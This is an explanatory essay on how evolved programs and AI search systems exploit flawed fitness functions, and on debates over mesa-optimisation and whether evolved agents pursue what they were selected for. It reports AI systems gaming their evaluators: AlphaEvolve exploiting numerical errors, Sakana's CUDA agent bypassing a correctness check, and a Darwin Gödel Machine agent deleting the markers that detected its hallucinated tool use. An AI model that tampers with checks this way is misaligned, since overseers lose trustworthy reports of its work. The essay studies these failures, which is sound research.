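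## How evolved programs satisfy the score but not the intention

An evolved candidate can get a high score without doing what its designer wanted. The evaluator and the selection operator may both work exactly as written and still produce something useless.

Researchers shared stories of such failures by word of mouth until Lehman and colleagues gathered them in a 2018 collection. They sent a call to digital evolution mailing lists, received 90 submissions, and chose 32 as a "greatest hits". The people behind each chosen story became co-authors, so the accounts are first-hand. Some of the 32 are valid solutions that nobody expected, or parallels with biology, rather than failures.

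The collection shows that the problem occurs in many kinds of system, but not how often. Nobody counted the runs that went as planned, and the organisers picked the most striking stories. On the other hand, nobody could submit an exploit they had never noticed. Lehman and colleagues conclude, probably rightly, that surprises are common, but say that measuring how common would take something like a survey of practitioners.

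### Formulas that reward the wrong thing

Karl Sims's 1994 simulated creatures had bodies made of connected blocks and small neural networks that drove the joints. Bodies and networks evolved together. Sims hoped the creatures would evolve limbs or snake-like movement, and scored each one on its average speed over the ground during a life of ten simulated seconds. Instead, they evolved tall, rigid bodies and gained speed by falling over. Some also somersaulted, which carried them further.

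Taller creatures scored higher because they moved farther when they fell. If a rigid tower 10 metres tall topples about its base, its centre moves 5 metres sideways, which averages 0.5 metres per second over ten seconds. A 20-metre tower scores twice as much, and a creature that shuffles along at 0.3 metres per second scores less than either. A mutation that lengthens one block is enough to raise the score, whereas walking requires several joints to move in a suitable rhythm. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before scoring its movement.

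Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump and had to fix his fitness formula more than once. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but in some the winner was a tall tower that never moved. He then measured the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. A motionless tower now scored nothing, but some very tall creatures appeared with scores nearly ten times as high as before. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. When the simulation started, the creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

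The second formula ruled out the failure that Krcah had seen, but it still didn't measure jumping. A third formula might use the height of the lowest block at each moment, so that a creature scores only when all of it is off the ground. Even that could reward a tall creature for pulling up its foot and dropping. As long as the score is a height and the body can grow, a taller body may raise the score more easily than a better jump.

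Other formulas fail because they leave out something every expert takes for granted. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that outperformed two published families of designs by a factor of two. It met the formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

### Tests that leave something out

GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to them. The user supplies a set of tests, and a program's fitness is the number of tests it passes. MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed, using tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

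A sorting program's output must be in order and must contain the same numbers as the input. For the input 3, 1, 2, the outputs "1, 2, 3", "7, 7" and the empty list are all in order, but only "1, 2, 3" contains the same numbers. Someone writing tests for human-written code can safely check only the order, because no person would try to repair a sorting program by making it return nothing.

In another GenProg project, the fitness function limited how much processor time a program could use, to prevent endless computation. Some evolved programs slept forever, which used no processor time. According to Lehman and colleagues, the researchers eventually got properly repaired programs in all these cases by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour.

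### Errors in the simulated world

A fitness function can measure the right quantity and still fail because the simulator calculates that quantity wrongly. When Sims evolved creatures to swim, his simulator calculated their motion in short time steps using Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant during each step. This worked well for ordinary motion, but errors built up when body parts moved quickly. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very fast, gaining energy from the errors and shooting through the water at unrealistic speeds.

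A weight on a spring shows how this can happen. A real one without friction keeps the same energy for ever. Under the simplest form of Euler's method, its energy after each step is

$$E_{\text{new}} = E\,(1+\omega^2\,\Delta t^2)$$

where Δt is the length of the step and ω measures how fast the weight oscillates. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a slow weight (ω = 1) gains about 1% in a second, which nobody would notice. A weight that swings about three times a second (ω = 20) has about 50 times as much energy after one second as it started with. The designer may test the simulator on slow movements and find nothing wrong, while selection favours whatever movements produce the largest errors.

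Nick Cheney and colleagues' simulator of soft robots saved computing time by taking longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Robots with only a few cells evolved, and during a long step their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected the contact. The force that pushed the cells out again made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. Cheney's group added damping at the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator chose its steps.

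Repairs of this kind don't always succeed. William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using their well-tested model of the forces between atoms as the fitness function. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected the model, the next results broke another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

The same weakness has appeared in mathematical searches with AlphaEvolve, the system in which a language model rewrites programs. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system exploited flaws in the set-up instead of finding genuine solutions. In the first problem they tried, the aim was to find a function f that makes this ratio as large as possible:

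$$\frac{\min_{0\le t\le 1}\int f(x)\,f(x+t)\,dx}{\left(\int |f(x)|\,dx\right)^2}$$

Other mathematicians had already proved that the ratio can't exceed 0.411, and had found functions that reach about 0.37. The evaluator estimated the integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve could propose any function. Every time, it eventually proposed a highly irregular function for which the estimate was badly wrong, and got an impossibly high score. Georgiev and colleagues say that they would now allow only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed size. The integrals of such functions reduce to finite sums, so the evaluator can compute them exactly.

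Georgiev and colleagues met a related problem when a condition had to hold everywhere but the evaluator checked it only at certain points. For example, an evaluator might test whether a function is never negative by trying only whole numbers. The function x(x − 1) passes because it is zero or positive at every whole number, but at x = 0.5 it is −0.25. A finer grid of test points leaves smaller gaps but slows the evaluation. For some problems, they compared a fast verifier that used rounded decimals with a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. For others, they ran the search on a coarse grid and then checked the results on a finer one.

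*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), another study that used AlphaEvolve, makes mathematicians responsible for designing scores that reflect the intended mathematics, interpreting what the search finds, and supplying the proofs.

### Candidates that interfere with the evaluator

The towers and swimmers stayed inside the simulated world, and the evaluator measured them from outside. That separation can fail when candidates are programs that run on the same computer as the evaluator. In one experiment on program repair, a program scored higher the closer its output was to the target output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores although they were clearly still broken. One program had deleted the target files when it ran, so the evaluator had nothing to compare outputs against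 and gave perfect scores to that program and all the others.

A random change, rather than selection, produced this program. Once it deleted the files, all the candidates had the same score, so selection could not favour it over its neighbours. A designer can prevent this particular failure by storing the files where candidates have no permission to change them.

A commercial example followed in February 2025, when Sakana AI announced its AI CUDA Engineer. The system uses language models and evolutionary optimisation to write CUDA kernels, the small programs that run calculations on Nvidia's graphics processors. Sakana claimed the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks. Outsiders could not reproduce the gains, and one user measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically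 speed up model training*, a reposted news story.

An update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. A kernel is supposed to be both correct and fast, but if the check doesn't work, only speed counts, and a kernel that skips part of the calculation can beat one that does all of it. The exploit also misled the company's researchers, who did not discover the flaw until after the company had published the scores.

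### Organisms that behaved differently under test

Charles Ofria ran into a different problem while studying how Avida's organisms cope with high mutation rates. He wanted to separate robustness to mutation from the faster copying that organisms gain by performing tasks, so he tried to stop them from getting faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent did, the system removed it.

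Copying rates stayed constant at first, as Ofria intended, and then started to rise. The test environment always gave organisms the same input numbers, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those numbers. They seemed not to reproduce at all in the test, so the system let them through. In the main population, where the inputs varied, they copied themselves faster than their ancestors.

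Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the inputs in the main population. This helped, but copying rates still rose. Organisms now performed the rewarded tasks at random, only some of the time. An organism that did a task half of the time had a 50% chance of not doing it during the test. The system ran the test only when a mutation occurred, so a mutant that passed the test could pass its faster copying on to unmutated offspring that were never tested.

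The fix that worked was to track copying rates along each line of descent in the main population and remove any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors. This directly measured the behaviour Ofria cared about, instead of relying on a sample taken elsewhere.

This failure is harder to detect than the empty-list sorter's. The sorter returns an empty list wherever it runs, so anyone who watches it during a test will see the fault. But someone who watched Ofria's organisms only in the test environment would have concluded that they did not reproduce.

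### Did anything model the evaluator?

In these cases, a candidate can score well by accident, because a random change raised its score and selection then copied the change. People often describe such candidates as if they had set out to fool their designers. That could be true in principle, if a candidate contained a model of how the evaluator works and used it to choose what to do.

The second explanation is enough for the older cases. Sims's mutations changed blocks and connections with no information about how he measured speed, and a tower could fall over without representing its score. Ofria's organisms come closer to needing more, because they responded to a sign that they were being tested. But this only required a program that behaved differently for different inputs. Avida organisms already read input numbers to perform tasks, and nothing suggests that they represented the test,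 its purpose or what would happen if they failed. When Ofria randomised the inputs, the organisms that spread did not need to distinguish the test from ordinary life.

Systems that use language models differ because the model may have read the evaluator's code, or guessed how it works, before it proposes a change. The best evidence comes from *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that evolves coding agents, programs that let a language model read, edit and run code. Each agent produces offspring by editing its own program, while the language model's weights stay fixed. Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks that the best agent solved on SWE-bench, a software benchmark, rose from 20% to 50%.

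In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve agents that didn't hallucinate tool use. When its context was very long, the language model sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result, such as a set of tests passing, without running anything. To detect this, they had the agent's program add special markers to the log whenever a tool really ran. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating tool use. Agents scored up to 2 points, averaged over three tasks.

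One agent scored 1.67 by partly solving the problem. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two rounds of changes, but it still hallucinated. It had removed the markers that the check relied on, despite an instruction not to change them, so the check could no longer detect hallucinations.

The evidence that this agent was modelling its evaluator is mixed. It had been told to leave the markers alone, so it had a clue that they mattered. But Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from it, and comments in its edited program describe the change as a move to a more structured log format. It may have tidied up the log and broken the check by accident.

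Zhang and colleagues mention a more informative comparison in passing. They found that agents exploited the score more often when the checking code was visible. Random mutation doesn't read code, so hiding the code would not affect it. The difference therefore suggests that the language model used what it read about the evaluator when it proposed changes. However, they give no figures, and if the agents could also edit the visible code, that may explain part of the difference.

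A system can also infer things about an evaluator that is hidden from it. In one of Georgiev and colleagues' experiments, AlphaEvolve had to maximise a hidden function, and the prompt revealed only that it had something to do with number theory. They also asked the system to look at its best earlier attempt and guess the general form of the solution, and it correctly identified the Möbius function as important. In another experiment, where they varied how much they told the system, it guessed the optimal function within a few attempts, apparently because the language model identified a famous inequality from the score. In both cases the inference helped to find what the mathematicians wanted, but the same ability could help a model find a flaw in an evaluator it has never seen.

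Even when a language model uses information about the evaluator, the program it writes may not contain that information. A CUDA kernel that gets past a correctness check is a sequence of instructions, whether or not the model that wrote it understood the check. In AlphaEvolve and the AI CUDA Engineer, any representation of the evaluator would be in the language model that proposes changes. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, it could be in the candidate itself, since each agent includes the language model that rewrites it.

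### Frequency and false alarms

How often exploits occur depends heavily on the tests. The *EvilGenie* benchmark (2025), which involves no evolution, measures how often language models exploit the scoring of programming problems. Nine of its problems turned out to be ambiguous, so the tests could reject a reasonable answer. In some of these, the expected output was arbitrary, and a model could hardly pass without hardcoding the answers or changing the tests. Models exploited the scoring much more often on the ambiguous problems than on the others, so a measured rate of cheating partly reflects the quality of the problems.

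Rates for single attempts also understate the risk in an evolutionary search, which makes many attempts and keeps those with the highest scores. Suppose one proposal in a thousand contains an exploit with a top score. If proposals are independent, the chance that a search meets at least one in N attempts is

$$1-(1-0.001)^N$$

If each attempt independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exploiting a flaw in the score, the chance that at least one does is about 63% for a thousand attempts and over 99% for five thousand. According to Georgiev and colleagues, AlphaEvolve typically uses thousands of samples from its language model. A flaw that testers would almost never hit in a few trials may therefore be nearly certain to turn up during a long run, and selection will then copy the program that exploits it.

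A suspicious score can also come from a correct solution. Babak Hodjat's team evolved a set of rules for forwarding the right one of several input signals, and the result seemed to have too few rules to work. They expected to find a bug in the fitness calculation, but when they tried every possible input, all the outputs were correct. The solution used the order in which the system evaluated the rules.

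Georgiev and colleagues had a similar experience with an inequality about polynomials. They believed they knew exactly which pairs of constants made it true, and ran AlphaEvolve to confirm this. The results suggested that slightly more pairs worked. When they examined the polynomials AlphaEvolve had found, they realised they had overlooked a consequence of their requirement that the roots sum to zero. Based on the result, they proposed two new inequalities, and another mathematician has since proved both.

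## Whether an evolved agent pursues what it was selected for

Most evolved agents have no inherited reward function that an experimenter could read, so people tend to infer an agent's goals from what evolution favoured. For example, if evolution kept the foragers with the most energy, people might conclude that the foragers are trying to get energy. Philosophers and biologists have argued about this inference for decades, mostly using animals and people as examples.

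### Selection of and selection for

The philosopher Elliott Sober used a child's toy to explain one source of confusion. *From Toys to Games* describes the toy as containing balls of different sizes and colours and a stack of platforms, with smaller holes in each lower platform. When a child shakes the toy, only the smallest balls reach the bottom. Suppose those balls all happen to be green. The toy then selects green balls, but it selects them for their size, so a small red ball would also reach the bottom.

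According to *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008), there is selection of a trait if individuals with the trait are fitter on average than those without it, but there is selection for the trait only if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. The covariance in the Price equation can therefore show that there was selection of a trait, but not whether there was selection for it.

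Sober was replying to Jerry Fodor, who accepted that the toy sorts by shape or size but denied that biology could have a theory of "selection for". Fodor argued that such a theory needs laws about which traits are fitter, and that there are none. Big creatures aren't fitter than small ones in general, since the world is full of both. Sober answered that Fodor had left out the environment. "Approaching red beats approaching blue" is false as a general law, but it is true of any grid where only the red berries are nourishing. In a computer run, the experimenter can also recolour the berries and see what happens, which leaves little room for Fodor's doubt.

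The forager is still harder to classify than the balls. A ball's colour makes no difference to whether it falls, but a forager can see only colour, so its habit of approaching red causes it to eat. By Sober's definition, there was selection for approaching red. There was also selection for approaching food, because the two habits produce the same movements on that grid. A berry raises the forager's energy because of its nutrition, not its colour, but we can't tell from that whether a signal inside the forager means "red" or "food".

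Philosophers call this the indeterminacy problem. Artiga (2011) writes in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* that the most common reply uses Sober's distinction to pick out one meaning, and that Goode and Griffiths seriously attacked this reply. Knowing why a habit spread is useful evidence about an agent, but it doesn't establish what, if anything, the agent represents.

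### Organisms that execute adaptations

An organism's genes are fixed before it meets any of the conditions it will live in. Tooby and Cosmides (1990) conclude in *The Past Explains the Present* that whatever makes an organism behave usefully must be an adaptation, which they define as a mechanism that worked for its ancestors. Their later chapter *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992) is the source of the well-known slogan that describes organisms as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers".

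LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* uses human taste to illustrate the slogan. People still have the tastes that helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. If taste buds maximised fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting.

Tooby and Cosmides give the example of children in Israeli kibbutzim, who grew up in small mixed groups with unrelated children and as adults showed little sexual interest in one another. The proposed explanation is a mechanism that treats anyone a person lived closely with in early childhood as a relative. Among human ancestors that cue was usually right and reduced inbreeding, but in a kibbutz it rules out suitable, unrelated partners. A researcher who assumes that people maximise fitness would look for some hidden advantage in avoiding these partners, and could probably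 construct a plausible one even if none existed. Tooby and Cosmides say that the present effect on fitness is irrelevant, because the mechanism would produce the same avoidance whether it helped or not.

They call the relevant past the environment of evolutionary adaptedness, and define it as a statistical composite of the conditions that ancestors met, weighted by their frequency and their effect on fitness. For the red-berry forager, it consists of all the grids its ancestors lived on. Red meant food on every one of those grids, so selection never favoured foragers that checked whether a red object was food.

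Tooby and Cosmides accept that some psychological mechanisms steer behaviour towards a goal state that the animal represents internally. In their view, it is a mistake to assume that this state must be fitness just because evolution tends to increase fitness.

### Organisms as if they maximised fitness

Many biologists nevertheless model animals as maximisers, with good results. One such model, the marginal value theorem, predicts that an animal feeding in patches will leave a patch when its rate of gain there drops to the average for the whole habitat. Real foragers come fairly close to this. A bird could do so without calculating an average, by following a rule such as "leave after ten seconds without food", if ten seconds was about right where its ancestors lived.

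Alan Grafen's "formal Darwinism" project tries to give this practice a mathematical foundation by connecting the Price equation to the mathematics of optimisation. Roughly, if every organism already does the best it can with its options and information, no available variant can spread, and conversely, if no variant could improve on a population, its organisms act as if they were maximising fitness.

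Samir Okasha is more cautious in his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. He accepts that biologists can usefully treat an organism as an agent when it has what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that its traits work together towards a single goal, but he doesn't think selection guarantees such unity. Tooby and Cosmides give a reason to share his caution. In a sexual species, different sets of genes in one body reproduce in different ways, so no single outcome is best for all of them. For example, genes that only mothers pass on gain nothing directly from sons. An organism of such a species therefore has no single fitness that it could maximise.

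Much of the apparent conflict arises because the two views answer different questions. A chess program executes instructions, and it also searches for the move with the best expected position. Similarly, an organism might execute adaptations and still behave much like a maximiser. The two views predict different behaviour when conditions change. On a grid where only blue berries provide energy, a forager that maximised energy would switch to them, at least once it had tried one, while a forager that executes the adaptation "approach red" would keep approaching red. Tooby and Cosmides accept the maximising model as a heuristic, provided nobody forgets it is a metaphor, which seems sensible.

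### Base objective and mesa-objective

The same problem arises with trained neural networks. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what, if anything, it optimises for. They count a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it.

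Their example of something that fails this test is a bottle cap. A designer searched through possible shapes to find one that keeps water in a bottle, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. Whether a system is an optimiser depends on how it works internally, so its effects on the world can't settle the question.

When a training process produces a network that is itself an optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues call the process the base optimiser and the network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below". The base objective is the criterion the training process uses to choose between networks, and the mesa-objective is the criterion the network uses to choose between its own outputs. The behavioural objective is whatever the system appears to be pursuing to an outside observer. Even a bottle cap, which optimises nothing, has a trivial behavioural objective.

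In an evolutionary run with a fitness function, that function is the base objective, and the mesa-objective is an internal objective in the sense used so far. Hubinger and colleagues call a mismatch between the designer's intention and the base objective an outer alignment problem, as with Sims's falling towers. An inner alignment problem is a mismatch between the base objective and the mesa-objective, which the towers couldn't have because they had no mesa-objective.

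Applied to agents from earlier sections, the test gives these results:

| Agent | What selection favoured | Does it compare options? | Internal objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant that moves if food is ahead and otherwise turns right | Pellets eaten | No | None |
| Forager with a fixed rule about red | Energy left | No | None |
| Forager that compares possible moves | Energy left | Yes, one move ahead | Red in view |
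| Planner in the corridor world | Worms eaten | Yes, several moves ahead | Mostly variety |
| Kanagawa and Doya's agents | Leaving descendants | Their trained networks may not | Inherited reward guides learning, but perhaps not each choice |

The learning algorithm in the last row is itself an optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because it searches through possible settings of the network, even if the resulting network only reacts to its inputs.

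Hubinger and colleagues give an example very similar to the forager, in which an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It then faces a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors. They call the agent robustly aligned with the base objective if it heads for the blue doors, and only pseudo-aligned if it heads for the red objects. In the second case, the agent's own objective matched the base objective only in the training mazes.

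A purely reactive agent, such as the forager with the fixed rule, can fail in the same way. Search matters because it lets an agent find new ways to reach the wrong target. If a wall stood between a forager and a red object, a forager with a fixed rule might keep pushing against the wall, while one that planned several moves ahead could find a way around it. Hubinger and colleagues say they don't know whether search is necessary or sufficient for this kind of coherent behaviour. The search condition is still a good way to avoid attributing a goal to every well-adapted creature.

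### Do humans pursue genetic fitness?

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate their terms with human evolution, which they call no more than an "evocative analogy". In their account, plants execute heuristics fixed in advance by selection. Humans also plan, but the objectives they plan for don't include inclusive genetic fitness, which is success in spreading copies of one's genes through offspring and relatives.

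Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has relied most heavily on this example. He argues that apes ate because they were hungry and mated because they enjoyed it, since they could not have reasoned about genetic fitness. When their descendants became able to reason about it, they kept the old motives and invented condoms. Soares also argues that hardly anyone would agree to die and be replaced by something that spread their genes more efficiently, though a real maximiser of genetic fitness would readily accept. He adds that most parents would still love a child who somehow lost its genome but remained the same person. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares made a similar case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One of their examples is the taste for sweetness, which people now satisfy with sucralose, a sweetener that provides almost no energy.

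Participants in this debate agree that humans do not consult their genetic fitness before every decision. They dispute whether this was a failure to acquire what evolution selected for, and what it implies for artificial minds.

Sotala, in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, argues that evolution selects for particular traits rather than for fitness, which measures how strongly those traits are selected. Suppose a moth breeder wants pale moths. Among 100 moths, 36 carry two copies of a gene for paleness, 48 carry one copy and 16 carry none. The breeder lets all of the first group reproduce, three quarters of the second and half of the third. If each chosen moth passes on 100 gene copies in total, split equally when it carries both genes, the paleness gene goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45. The rival gene goes from 80 copies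 to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5.

This breeder wanted pale moths, so it would be odd to say the breeder was selecting for fitness. The fitness figures measure how much that preference helped the gene. Birds that eat the more visible moths would produce the same figures. When soot darkened English woodland, selection favoured dark moths, and when the air became cleaner it favoured pale ones again. *Concepts of fitness and selection* takes a related position, arguing that four different definitions of fitness all make it a measure of the intensity of selection, and that the basic theory of evolution can do without the word.

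Sotala then argues that humans still have the drives that selection gave them. These include wanting sex, wanting children and wanting to look after children, and their relative weight depends on circumstances. Contraception is newer than the wish to limit families. Among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, anthropologists recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births. In a 2022 survey, 22% of respondents neither had children nor wanted them, so most either had children or wanted them. If evolution selected for caring about offspring, it largely worked, and the trait has survived an enormous growth in human abilities.

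### Does a shifting target matter?

A reader called leogao replied that causation runs in opposite directions for the moth breeder and the birds. The breeder picks a colour first, and that choice determines which moths are fit. In the woods, the surroundings determine which moths survive, and the favoured colour follows from that. Selection switched from pale to dark because dark moths had begun to survive better, not at random. Unlike "being pale", "surviving and reproducing" describes what was selected for in both periods.

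leogao also points out that shifting targets are normal in machine learning. A program that learns Go by playing against copies of itself may gain from a tactic early on and lose by it later, once its opponents have learned the defence. Its objective throughout is to win. Sotala answers that evolution can go further and reverse what it rewards. Bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote do well until every survivor is immune. Bacteria that save energy by making neither then do better, until the toxin pays again. Sotala compares this to rewarding a Go program for winning and then, once it wins reliably, for losing.

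That comparison seems too strong, because the toxin is a means of reproducing, like a tactic in Go, and bacteria never gain by leaving fewer descendants than their rivals. But Sotala is right that no trait corresponding to "fitness" was under selection alongside colour or toxin. Sober distinguishes source laws, which say what makes a trait advantageous in a given setting, from consequence laws, which say how an advantage changes a population. He concedes that two cases of selection for different traits may have little else in common. The common element that leogao points to belongs to the consequence laws, and Sotala's traits to the source laws. Whether to call that element evolution's objective is mostly a choice of words.

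Whichever choice is made, it remains a factual question whether the old drives still lead to as many descendants as they once did. The drives may continue yet lead to far fewer, and leogao's version of the analogy requires only that. Sotala accepts this weaker version but rejects a stronger one, on which humans now do things entirely divorced from what evolution favoured. Human history seems to offer poor support for the stronger version, but it includes only a few generations of reliable contraception, too few to show where birth rates will settle.

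The philosopher William MacAskill raised a different objection in a 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He argued that evolution never tried to make creatures that would pursue genetic fitness in unfamiliar surroundings, whereas people who train an AI system can try to make it behave well in unfamiliar situations. He accepts the facts about humans but questions whether they predict how AI systems will behave. A designer who foresees blue berries can include them in the trials, but the objection has less force for a change that nobody foresees.

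### An optimiser without a written objective

Another criticism is that evolution isn't an optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because it has no objective represented anywhere. Fowler, in *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes*, adds that evolution can cycle through the same states. Side-blotched lizards have several throat colours, and the most common colour changes in a repeating cycle. If each change increased a single fixed measure, the population could never return to where it started.

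A commenter replied that an optimisation process needs no written objective, and gave a line of computer code as an example. It repeatedly updates a number y by the rule

$$y \leftarrow y\left(1.5 - \frac{x\,y^2}{2}\right)$$

With x equal to 4 and a starting value of 0.4, y becomes 0.472, then about 0.498, and approaches 0.5, which is 1/√4. The rule finds the y for which 1/y² equals x, but no line of the program calculates how far y is from that goal. The commenter suggests counting an objective if someone can work it out fairly directly from the mechanism, without running the whole process to see where it ends up. This criterion would exclude bottle caps but include processes that compute the update without first computing the objective.

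The commenter also mentioned AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing itself. Its best strategy depended on its current opponent, and nothing in principle prevented such training from cycling through the same strategies. Fowler conceded that the example had greatly weakened the argument, and said that the "explicit representation" part of the definition probably needs changing. Rock, paper, scissors is a simpler example, in which the rule for winning is written down and never changes, but a population evolving under it can cycle forever.

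### Scoring humanity as a success

Some people accept that evolution had an objective and say that humans met it. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell argues that the right test is the score itself, the number of gene copies, and that humans have scored more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape species. If intelligence tended to make species lose interest in reproducing, we might expect to find ruins left by intelligent species that died out this way. Cannell notes that nobody has found any, but acknowledges a selection effect, since a species that had died out this way could not be here to consider the question.

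This is a good argument against the claim that a mind with other goals must do badly by selection's standard. It isn't evidence that humans want genetic fitness, and Cannell doesn't say that they do. Cannell thinks that making people think only about genetic fitness would probably have been a bad design, which fits the finding that agents with limited foresight often do better with a reward other than fitness.

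Cannell's critics object to how the score counts success. A reader called TekhneMakre says that evolution promotes genes that increase their share of the gene pool, not their total number of copies, and the two can conflict. Suppose that organisms reproduce asexually and a share p of them carry a certain gene. Non-carriers leave 1.2 − 0.4p offspring each, and carriers always leave 0.1 more. When the gene is rare, carriers leave about 1.3 offspring and non-carriers about 1.2, so the gene spreads. Once every organism carries it, each leaves only 0.9 offspring, so the number of copies falls by a tenth every generation even though the gene's share is 100%.

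Cannell replies that groups and species also compete, so selection at those levels works against such genes. TekhneMakre answers that nearly all the power of selection comes from competition within a gene pool. They disagree about how strong selection is at different levels, a factual question that biologists have long studied. *Thoughts on Evo-Bio Math and Mesa-Optimization* also raises the possibility that natural selection targets relative fitness specifically in sexual species, and not in general.

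The choice of measure also decides which species counts as the winner. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* (tailcalled, 2024) observes that a marine bacterium, *Pelagibacter communis*, comes first by number of individuals, with about 10²⁸. Trees do best by mass, and algae and grasses by the flow of energy through them. One commenter proposed counting all the energy that a species controls, including power stations, which puts humans first. Since no fact about evolution favours one of these measures, there is no single winner. This doesn't affect Soares's argument, which concerns what human minds pursue, and that would be the same if there were only a thousand people.

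### "Need not" and "cannot"

People debating this question often conflate the claim that selection for X need not produce an agent that wants X with the stronger claim that it cannot.

The first claim needs only one clear example. Humans are one, at least if X is genetic fitness, and the corridor planner is another. A commenter on tailcalled's post makes a stronger claim, that an agent need not want X even if it fully understands X and knows that a process rewarding X created it. The commenter thinks humans are the only example of this so far. Most artificial candidates couldn't be examples, because an ant program or a robot controller has no concept of fitness. Coding agents such as those in the Darwin Gödel Machine contain a language model that can read about benchmarks and selection, so artificial evolution may now be able to test the stronger claim too.

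Such examples, however many there are, can't prove that an evolved agent cannot pursue what it was selected for, and the corridor world offers a counterexample. An agent there that could see the worm and plan far enough ahead needed a reward only for eating, so a search that scores agents by worms eaten could keep one whose only objective is to eat worms.

The human case is also weak evidence that selection cannot produce an agent that pursues fitness, because selection can act only on variants that exist. *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* notes that evolution may miss a solution that would be obvious to an engineer because the right mutations never occurred. No early human could have had a heritable, explicit wish to maximise inclusive genetic fitness, since nobody had the concept. Even a creature with such a wish would have had to predict its descendants several generations ahead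 to choose a meal, whereas hunger guides that choice more quickly and usually well enough.

People who worry about AI systems mostly need a claim between these two: that a mismatch is likely, or that it is likely to be large. How often mismatches occur depends on the learning process, the variety of the training environments and the objectives the agent can represent, and we can't estimate it from the evolution of one species.

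### What a written fitness function settles

Several of these arguments hardly arise when the fitness function is explicit. Nobody has to debate whether the forager's evolution was "really" about energy, red or relative numbers of offspring, because the evaluator and the selection operator are both in the code. The designer can log every grid on which the foragers lived and any change in the target between generations, so nobody has to reconstruct the environment of evolutionary adaptedness. The designer, unlike nature, also had an intention, so it makes sense to ask whether the result satisfies it.

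The remaining factual questions are about the agent: whether it compares options, what it represents when it does, and what it will do when red no longer indicates food. We can't answer them by reading the fitness function, however clearly it is written.

The written fitness function also doesn't always account for all of the selection. The robots that had to perform a task, for example, also spread their genomes by meeting more robots. Whether they were selected for the task or for meeting others is partly a factual question, because an experimenter can change the radio's range and measure how this affects which genomes spread. Tierra has no written function, so to learn what its parasites were selected for, we have to find out, as biologists do, which traits caused them to leave more copies among the hosts present.

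## How to test what an evolved agent is optimising

On the grid where the foragers evolved, red berries provide energy and nothing else is red. A forager that seeks red would therefore go to the same berries as one that seeks energy, and nobody could distinguish them by watching for longer on that grid. The same is true of any proxy that never diverged from fitness while the agent was evolving.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) formalises this problem for trained agents. In a game, a share α of the training levels and a share β of the levels the agent meets later distinguish the true goal from a proxy. A wrong goal is most likely to survive training when α is close to 0, and it matters most when β is close to 1. For the forager, α is exactly 0. A slightly larger α might not help much. Suppose blue berries provide energy on one grid in a hundred, and a forager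 that seeks red ends its life there with 40 units less energy than one that seeks energy. Averaged over all grids, the difference is only 0.4 units, so selection against seeking red would be weak.

### Putting red and energy in conflict

An experimenter can separate the two hypotheses with a new grid, on which blue berries provide energy and red ones don't. The forager must be able to learn this, because a forager that sought energy but still treated red berries as food would choose red too. If the foragers evolved with an energy sensor and some memory, the experimenter can first let one of them eat several berries of each colour, then offer it a red berry and a blue berry, equally far away, ten times.

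Suppose each hypothesis predicts its favoured choice 90% of the time, to allow for slips, and the forager chooses red nine times. The evidence favours "seek red" over "seek energy" by

$$\frac{0.9^9\times 0.1}{0.1^9\times 0.9}=9^8\approx 43{,}000{,}000$$

to one. Each red choice multiplies the odds by nine, and the single blue choice divides them by nine.

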